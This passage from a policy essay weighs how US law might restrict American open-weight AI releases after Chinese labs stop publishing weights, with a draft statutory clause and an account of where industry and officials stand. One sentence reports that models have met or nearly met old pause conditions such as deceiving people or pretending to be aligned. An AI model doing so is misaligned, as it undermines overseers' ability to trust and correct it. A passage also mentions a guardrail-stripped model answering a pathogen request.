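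These clauses make a company's promises easier to keep, but they have problems that a government trigger could share. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. Because both of its promises to delay require strong evidence, it usually won't delay when it is uncertain. A US trigger would be easier to check, because anyone can see whether a Chinese lab has published weights, while few outsiders can judge a rival company's safeguards.

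The other problem is that if two companies may each relax their standards when the other does, one careless release can start a downward spiral at both. A trigger that loosened US limits after every foreign release would carry the same risk for the most dangerous capabilities. Each company also decides for itself whether its clause applies, so outsiders have little reason to trust the decision.

### Automatic effect or an official finding

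An automatic trigger takes effect when the indicator crosses its threshold, so companies can't lobby anyone to ignore it, but nobody can correct a mistake either. If the condition had been any official Chinese restriction, an automatic limit would have started in October 2026, while Moonshot was still publishing.

An official who has to make a finding can catch such mistakes, but can also stall. The legal basis for findings about foreign conduct is old. An 1890 tariff law let in sugar, coffee and some other goods duty-free, but required the president to restore the duties on those goods from any country that treated American products unfairly. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Field v. Clark* (1892), reasoning that the president was only determining whether the condition Congress had set was met.

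Congress could compromise by making a light measure, such as testing, automatic and requiring a finding before a heavy one, such as blocking a release. A false alarm would then lead only to some unnecessary testing.

Congress also has to choose who certifies the facts. The Commerce Department has staff who can test models, but they answer to political appointees. Congress can't use one of its own officers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down automatic spending cuts because Congress could remove the official who determined them. A private group such as Epoch AI could supply measurements, but it has no public duty to keep producing them.

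A published method may protect the result better than an independent certifier would, because outsiders can download the weights, rerun the tests and show when the official result is wrong. This works less well for biological weapons, where the test questions themselves may be too dangerous to publish.

### One indicator or several

Developers can easily follow a single indicator, but a flaw in it goes straight into policy. With two indicators, Congress has to decide whether one is enough. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real closure, and that their errors are independent. (All these numbers are invented.)

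| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real closure |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 5 percent | 80 percent |
| Both must agree | 0.25 percent | 64 percent |
| Either is enough | About 10 percent | 96 percent |

Accepting either one as enough suits a less burdensome measure such as testing, where missing a closure is worse than a false alarm, while requiring both to agree suits a ban. As with repeated readings, having two helps less if both rely on the same benchmark.

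A limit also needs a test of the American model itself, because the loss of foreign supply shows only that a limit could work.

### Deadlines, proof and expiry

A deadline for officials to decide whether the condition holds changes little unless missing it has a consequence. If the condition is then treated as unmet, officials can disable the trigger by doing nothing. If it is treated as met, their delay could block a harmless model, and a court that regards weights as speech would probably object. A missed deadline could instead start compulsory testing, while a ban would still require proof.

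The burden of proof matters most for models whose test results are unclear. Those models stay private if the developer must prove they are safe, but are released if the government must prove they are dangerous. The easy tests that Karnofsky describes suggest a way to split the burden. A developer could clear a weak model by showing that it fails a quick test, and the government would have to prove that any model that does well is dangerous.

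The exit condition can be simpler than the drought rule's, which has to account for the reservoir falling again. Published weights stay available, so the limit can end the day a foreign developer releases a model that matches the restricted ability.

An expiry date would end the law itself unless Congress renewed it. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 ended this way in 2004. Expiry makes Congress reconsider a rule whose tests may be out of date. But if the period is too short, a developer can hold back a finished model until the law expires.

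### How a trigger fails

The hardest failure to notice is that nobody ever makes the finding. The signs are a missed deadline, a review that never ends, or a new definition that appears just as the old one is about to apply. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that something like this has already happened with AI safety in general. It considers conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as models deceiving people or pretending to be aligned, and finds that models have met or nearly met them without any pause. Nobody had promised to pause under those conditions, so this is more evidence of shifting tolerance than of a broken rule. But the same shift could lead an official to decide that a closure no longer matters much.

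Developers may also rush their weights out before the rule starts, since a six-month waiting period is public and American labs would know the deadline. The signs of a rush would be a cluster of releases just before the deadline, with thinner test reports than usual. Those releases could be more dangerous than the ones the labs had planned, so a badly timed trigger might do more harm than no trigger. The Diffusion rule gave companies about four months to comply, which is reasonable for data-center security but would give a lab time to publish a nearly finished model. China avoided the problem in October 2026 by making its registration requirement apply at once, even to exports already under way.

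Beijing could try to steer the result in either direction. To keep American releases unrestricted, it could have one lab publish a token model shortly before the deadline. If that model matched the closed ones on dangerous tasks, a US limit would achieve little, and the trigger should stay off whatever Beijing's motives were. The tactic would work only if officials measured something other than performance on dangerous tasks. High general scores alongside weak results on those tasks would suggest a token model, though Kimi K3 fitted that description without any sign of such a plan.

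Beijing could trigger a US limit by ordering its labs to withhold their best models for six months, then let them publish again once the limit had started. Chinese labs would lose users abroad during that time. Beijing would also gain little if the limit covered only American models far more capable than the published foreign ones and ended when a foreign lab next released a model that matched them.

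Finally, the measure may arrive after the release it was meant to catch. If officials wait 180 days to confirm a closure, take 30 more to make a finding and allow 60 before the rule starts, nine months will have passed, and a lab that releases a model every four months will have published two. A sign of this failure is that the models the rule covers are no more dangerous than American ones already available. Officials can avoid most of the delay by preparing the tests and the finding during the first 180 days.

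### What the US-China channel could add

Officials would have an easier job if Beijing told them what Chinese labs planned to publish. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries set up an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the proposal. Later that month, during Xi's state visit, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident.

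A lab's decision to stop publishing hardly counts as an incident, so neither government would have to report it, though they could agree to add such notices. China's commerce ministry may learn of some releases in advance, if companies register them. A notice that a model was delayed, not canceled, would help American officials interpret a gap between releases. But they couldn't verify it, and Beijing could send whatever message suited it, so a notice would be a good reason to start checking but a poor substitute for the missing weights.

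The channel is also far from ready. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what they would report or what would follow an alert. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but China's public summary of the dialogue did not list that subject. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should be involved in major military decisions, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on model releases.

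Reciprocity would be more valuable than notice. Each country could keep model weights private above the same tested capability level for as long as the other did. Companies could no longer justify a dangerous release by assuming that a rival abroad would publish anyway. Each side could easily detect a violation, because the weights would be public, but could not reverse it. It could only threaten to stop cooperating on the next capability.

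Such a deal needs shared tests and definitions. A consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected the talks to seek an agreed definition of a frontier model. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the issues that still need attention. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will end up with "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds. There is also political resistance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. For now, a US trigger has to work without Beijing's help.

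### A draft clause

The following wording is for a statute that would cover moderate dangers, where a foreign trigger is most useful.

> (a) The foreign-release condition is met when a closed Chinese model has been on sale for 180 days and no foreign developer has published weights that match it on the listed tests. The Secretary of Commerce shall report every month on whether this condition is met. If a report is late, the condition counts as met. (b) From the 90th day of sale, a developer must submit a covered model for testing 60 days before publishing its weights. (c) Once the condition is met, a court shall bar publication if the Secretary proves within those 60 days that the model substantially exceeds every published foreign model on a listed danger. (d) The condition ends when a foreign developer publishes matching weights. This section expires after three years.

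| Wording | What it does |
|---|---|
| "a closed Chinese model" | Any closed model can start the clock, so a lab can't reset it by launching a newer one. If no foreign weights matched Qwen4-Max, testing would begin in mid-February 2027 and limits could begin in mid-May. |
| "no foreign developer" | A match from France or the United Arab Emirates counts, because attackers could use that model too. |
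| "the listed tests" | Officials choose tests of dangerous abilities in advance, so a token model with good general scores doesn't count. |
| "If a reading is late" | Officials can't disable the trigger by staying silent. Their silence leads to testing, but a ban still needs proof. |
| "From the 90th day" | Testing starts halfway through the countdown, so developers who rush can't skip it. |
| "a covered model" | A definition based on training compute would spare small developers and most people who fine-tune models. |
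| "60 days" | This allows about 30 days for testing and 30 for the court, and delays each covered release by up to two months. |
| "the Secretary proves" | The government carries the burden, which helps the clause survive a First Amendment challenge. |
| "substantially exceeds every published foreign model" | Developers stay free to publish anything that adds little to what people can already download. |
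| "The condition ends" | The limit stops as soon as it no longer protects anyone. |
| "expires after three years" | Congress has to look again at the tests and the list of dangers. |

If Chinese labs removed hacking material only from the versions they published, the condition could hold without a real closure. Paragraph (c) would limit the damage, because an American model with similar filtering would probably not exceed the foreign ones by much.

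The strongest objection is that the foreign-release condition lets through some of the releases that matter most. If Chinese labs publish everything they have, but an American lab builds an open model far better at hacking than any of theirs, the condition isn't met. The American lab can then publish immediately, even if Chinese labs need a year to catch up. The comparison in paragraph (c) would catch this model by itself, so critics could reasonably ask why Congress should wait for a closure before applying that comparison.

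Without the foreign condition, every covered American release would face 60 days of testing and a possible lawsuit, including those that a Chinese lab would soon match. That is a good reason to wait while Chinese open models are level with American ones or ahead, as they were in December 2026, but not if American open models pull far ahead. Help with weapons of mass destruction would need a separate rule with no closure requirement.

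## Which triggers could win political support

Even a well-designed trigger has to pass Congress and then survive the developers and politicians who want it repealed. In late 2026, a plan to limit American open-weight releases would have few supporters at first. Almost everyone who took a public position on open weights that summer opposed a ban, including Anthropic, which some people had accused of wanting one. But many also accepted safety testing, and a few wanted to keep models that fail the tests off the market.

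### The July statement for open weights

The argument began when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Reports followed that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia and its allies responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's first posted version had 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed 32, including OpenAI. By August the statement had about 270 signers, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

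The signers want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argue that open weights lower prices, let customers keep control of their data, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. Just Security points out that they never mention China, although Chinese models started the dispute.

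The wording leaves some room for a reserve policy. A limit that waits for a stated condition is meant to avoid acting prematurely, and the signers favor protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." They don't explain what would demonstrate a harm. Some might accept a government test, while others might insist on an actual attack.

The signers also have different interests. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, so a limit on open releases would do them little harm. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models. It has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model in October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Reflection would have much more to lose from a limit than OpenAI would.

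### Proposals to publish more, with conditions

The leading American labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving this protection to labs that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. It argues that many developers choose Chinese models because American open releases are one-off events that developers can't plan around.

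This already includes a limit, since a model that failed its evaluation would stay private. But it would bind only the labs that wanted the antitrust protection. It would also fit badly with a trigger that limits American releases after a foreign closure, because companies that build on American models would value a release schedule much less if a decision in Beijing could interrupt it.

Hedlin's plan to pay for safer American open models sets a similar condition: the government would pay only for models that met its safety criteria. Hedlin also gives a diplomatic reason for the plan. If the United States proposed safety rules for open models but had none capable enough to be covered, China might see the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. Hedlin calls a ban a big mistake but expects open models to need different safety rules from closed ones, so a narrow limit based on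 tests might be acceptable.

### Testing open and closed models alike

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the July statement, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a post on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants the government to require safety tests before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed, and to exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

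Amodei disputes the signers' view that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a future model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. Amodei wants tests to settle such questions and believes this approach is close to a consensus.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here too, because cheap open models compete with its own. A failed test would also be a smaller setback for Anthropic than for an open-weight developer, because Anthropic could add a filter to its service and retake the test.

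MacCarthy goes further and wants a ban on any model that fails its assessment. Critics reply that criminals would download the weights anyway, but MacCarthy answers that most people would need a hosting site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, both of which US law can reach. MacCarthy relies on cooperation with other governments, especially China's, for facilities outside US jurisdiction. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* likewise proposes letting models into the American market only if they pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

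The best-known objection to mandatory testing comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who says that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026). Many Americans associate the DMV, the state office that issues driver's licenses, with long lines. A firm deadline for the government would answer part of this complaint but would not satisfy people who think companies should not need permission at all.

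### The economic case against open weights

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, objects to open weights for a different reason. Ball calls them "inherently decelerationist" because free models make it less profitable to build better ones, so companies will invest less. If open weights came to dominate, Ball expects the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure, which Ball calls "full AI communism."

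Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that free products often move profits elsewhere without ending investment. The free operating system Linux copies many functions of Windows, yet Android and much of the cloud-computing business run on it. Stout adds that free models are little threat if customers will still pay for the best models, and that if they won't, the extra quality was not worth the price.

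The Linux example shows that companies can make money around a free product, but not that they could recover the billions of dollars a frontier model costs, so Ball's worry deserves more credit than Stout gives it. But a reserve policy would do little to address that worry, because limiting a few dangerous American models would leave most of the free competition in place while Chinese labs kept publishing. If they stopped, that competition would shrink without any US rule. Ball is therefore not an obvious ally for a trigger of this kind, and OpenAI signed the statement on the other side.

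### What administration officials have pursued

Officials have paid more attention to how Chinese labs build their models than to whether they publish them. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. He also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible.

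Uren (2026) notes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that even Ball doubted that distillation could explain how good K3 was. If the distillation accusation is correct, Moonshot's conduct would have been just as wrong had it kept K3 closed. That conduct would give officials a reason to punish Moonshot, but not to stop an American company from publishing its own work.

Some of the pressure on officials may come from American labs. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that leading labs or their allies ask for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and Amodei denies in his post that it is true of Anthropic.

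The government has been promoting American open models. Hedlin cites the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative as an example. An administration that pays people to develop open models will probably be slow to ban their release.

### Why limits on Chinese models are easier to argue for

Politicians have found measures against Chinese models easier to defend than limits on American releases. Such limits stop an American company from publishing its own model, while measures against Chinese models restrict who may use them or what American companies may sell to their developers.

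One reason is that they can point to test results. CNAS (2026) counts five reports since January 2025 in which CAISI, the government's testing center, examined Chinese open-weight models. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This difference matters to an agency choosing a chatbot for its staff, but less to the debate about open release, because users can also train the refusals out of an American open model.

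A Lawfare essay compares open weights to the subsidized equipment that Chinese telecom companies used to win foreign customers. Congress has already restricted Huawei, one of those companies, so members can present rules for Chinese AI as an extension of existing policy. A procurement ban also avoids most of the free-speech problem, since the government decides only what its own agencies buy.

Limits on American models do more visible harm at home. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any company could download it and run it anywhere. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Another Lawfare essay describes these launches as responses to the restrictions. The labs must have built the models earlier, but they quickly used the restrictions in their marketing.

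So far, the measures that have advanced mostly concern government use. A defense law orders the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems, according to Lawfare. Zhou describes two broader proposals, neither of which was law in mid-October:

| Proposal | Whose use it would restrict | How far it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act, introduced October 1 | All federal agencies | AI models from "foreign entities of concern," and software built on them |
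| Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill for 2027 | The Defense Department | Models linked to ten named Chinese companies, and models substantially derived from them |

Both could affect companies that never sell AI to the government directly. A software firm that built a product on Qwen might have to replace the model before selling the product to a federal agency. Some firms may avoid Chinese models altogether rather than maintain two versions.

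Despite threats to use the Entity List against Chinese open-weight developers over distillation, officials had not done so as of October 15, according to Zhou. By then, Anthropic had introduced its own defenses, which it said reduced the amount of model reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Sacks suggested that such defenses could make government action less urgent.

A listing would also do little about models that are already public, because, as Stout notes, Americans could still download them. A third Lawfare essay similarly argues that sanctions can limit the chips and software that Chinese labs receive but leave in place the incentives that lead the labs to publish, such as computing vouchers from Chinese cities.

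Limits on Chinese models are easier to pass only when they are narrow. The possibility of a ban on ordinary commercial use was enough to bring Nvidia's coalition together. If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, these limits would matter less each year because there would be no new models to exclude.

### Four candidate triggers

The table assumes that each trigger would lead to a limit on American releases.

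| Trigger | Who could accept it | How easily the public could follow it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign law bans open releases | Some security officials, but few supporters of open models | Easily, if the law is a plain ban | It punishes American companies for a decision in Beijing |
| The open-closed gap widens | Some researchers, but few open-weight developers | With difficulty | It restricts open developers when their closed rivals do well |
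| Government tests find a dangerous capability | Anthropic, MacCarthy and perhaps some signers of the July statement | Fairly easily, if officials can describe the test | It creates a slow licensing office with secret tests |
| Investigators trace a serious incident to open weights | Most groups, once it has happened | Very easily | It comes too late |

#### A foreign legal ban

A ban has a date and a text, so a member of Congress could explain this trigger in one sentence. Anything less than a ban would be harder to explain. After China published its draft export controls in October 2026, Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics had to explain that an export control usually does not mean an export ban, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Opponents and supporters of a US limit would have argued over what the draft meant, and most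 voters could not have judged who was right.

The trigger could also become a trade issue. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, warned that the United States might retaliate against the draft with restrictions of its own. A limit that took effect then would look like retaliation, even though it would restrict American companies. US negotiators might also offer to suspend it in exchange for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. The draft came out while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), so negotiators would have been tempted to make such an offer.

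#### A widening gap

A politician who had to defend a gap trigger on television would probably lose the argument, because the trigger restricts open models when they lag behind closed ones, and most people would expect the reverse. The policy is sound, since a near-frontier release adds more danger when no equal is about to appear, but that reasoning is complicated to explain.

Open-weight developers would also object that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could trigger new limits on their open competitors by releasing much better closed models, which would widen the gap. Others could suspect the three companies of doing this deliberately even if they were not. An agency could still use the gap to decide when to investigate, since an investigation would attract less opposition than a limit.

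#### A capability found in government tests

This trigger comes closest to what several groups already support. Amodei and MacCarthy want mandatory testing, the Manhattan Institute and Hedlin tie the benefits they propose to safety criteria, and the July statement praises rigorous evaluation. They agree less on what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy would ban it. The Manhattan Institute would only stop it from counting toward a lab's promised releases, while the July signers reject prohibition as a response to the risks of open weights.

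The public could understand a result such as "the model took over a simulated company network without help." A score on a classified test would be harder to trust, especially after the unexplained restriction on Anthropic in June. Officials could publish what each test measures, even when they have to keep the questions secret.

A trigger of this kind doesn't need a foreign condition to work, but including one might help it win political support. A senator who worries about losing to China could vote for a limit that applies only to models well ahead of anything Chinese labs have published.

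#### A serious incident

A major attack would persuade more people than any index. It would also provide the evidence of actual harm that the July signers requested. Uren expects that open models will soon be capable of the kind of hacking that hit Hugging Face in July, and that someone will remove their safeguards.

But that intrusion came from OpenAI's closed models, so officials would have to be careful about assigning blame. If Congress had acted on a first guess that open weights were responsible, it would have restricted the wrong models. Tracing an attack to an open model may also be difficult, because a criminal who runs the model privately leaves no records with its developer.

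The weights would also already be public. If they were Chinese, a limit on American releases would not have prevented the attack, and Congress would be more likely to respond with a ban on Chinese models. An incident could still win enough votes for a law that members had prepared beforehand. If they had no law ready, they might rush through a broad ban in a few weeks.

A public demonstration might have some of the same effect without the damage. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The exchange is alarming and easy to understand, but it would be weak evidence for a limit because the answer might have been wrong or no more useful than a textbook.

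### Whether a closure would remove the main objection

Supporters of a closure trigger could claim that a closure removes the main objection to US limits, because it would undercut the argument that China would publish anyway. A closure would do less to address the July statement's warning about driving innovation overseas.

The coalition's arguments about prices and control of data have nothing to do with China. A closure would leave customers with fewer alternatives and therefore more reason to oppose a US limit.

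Commentators had already made this case before the October draft. In July, after reports that Beijing might restrict its best models, Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, urged the United States to do the opposite. Hsu, of the Hudson Institute, expected Washington to be inclined to respond with its own ban and called that a mistake. Hsu saw China's move as a chance for the United States and its allies to publish better open models on a dependable schedule.

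Reactions to the draft itself followed a similar pattern, and no one seems to have responded by calling for limits on American open weights. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described a potential shift in Beijing's support for open weights and what it would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on. The Straits Times column raised concerns about startups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute published its plan for more American releases a week after the draft.

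These reactions show only how people first responded, and they come mostly from think tanks and columnists, not members of Congress. Chinese labs were also still publishing the best open models, so there was no powerful American release to worry about. The politics could be different a year after Chinese labs actually stopped publishing open models, if an American lab were about to release the most dangerous model that anyone could download.

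Political support for limits triggered by China closing its models would depend largely on why it closed them. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a government torn between openness and the fear of spreading capabilities it can't control. If Chinese officials justified a ban by citing specific hacking or biological dangers, Americans who wanted limits could argue that even a government with much to gain from open models had found them too risky. If Chinese labs closed their models to earn more money, the closure would look like a chance for American companies to win their customers.

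A proposal would therefore have the best chance if a closure did not immediately trigger a limit. The closure could instead trigger funding for American open models and compulsory testing of the most capable ones, with a limit only for models that fail. This would give Hsu and Hedlin more American releases and give Amodei and MacCarthy testing. Sacks would probably still object to the testing, and some of the July signers would object to the limit. Congress would also have to fund the new American models, which would cost far more than banning federal use of Chinese ones.
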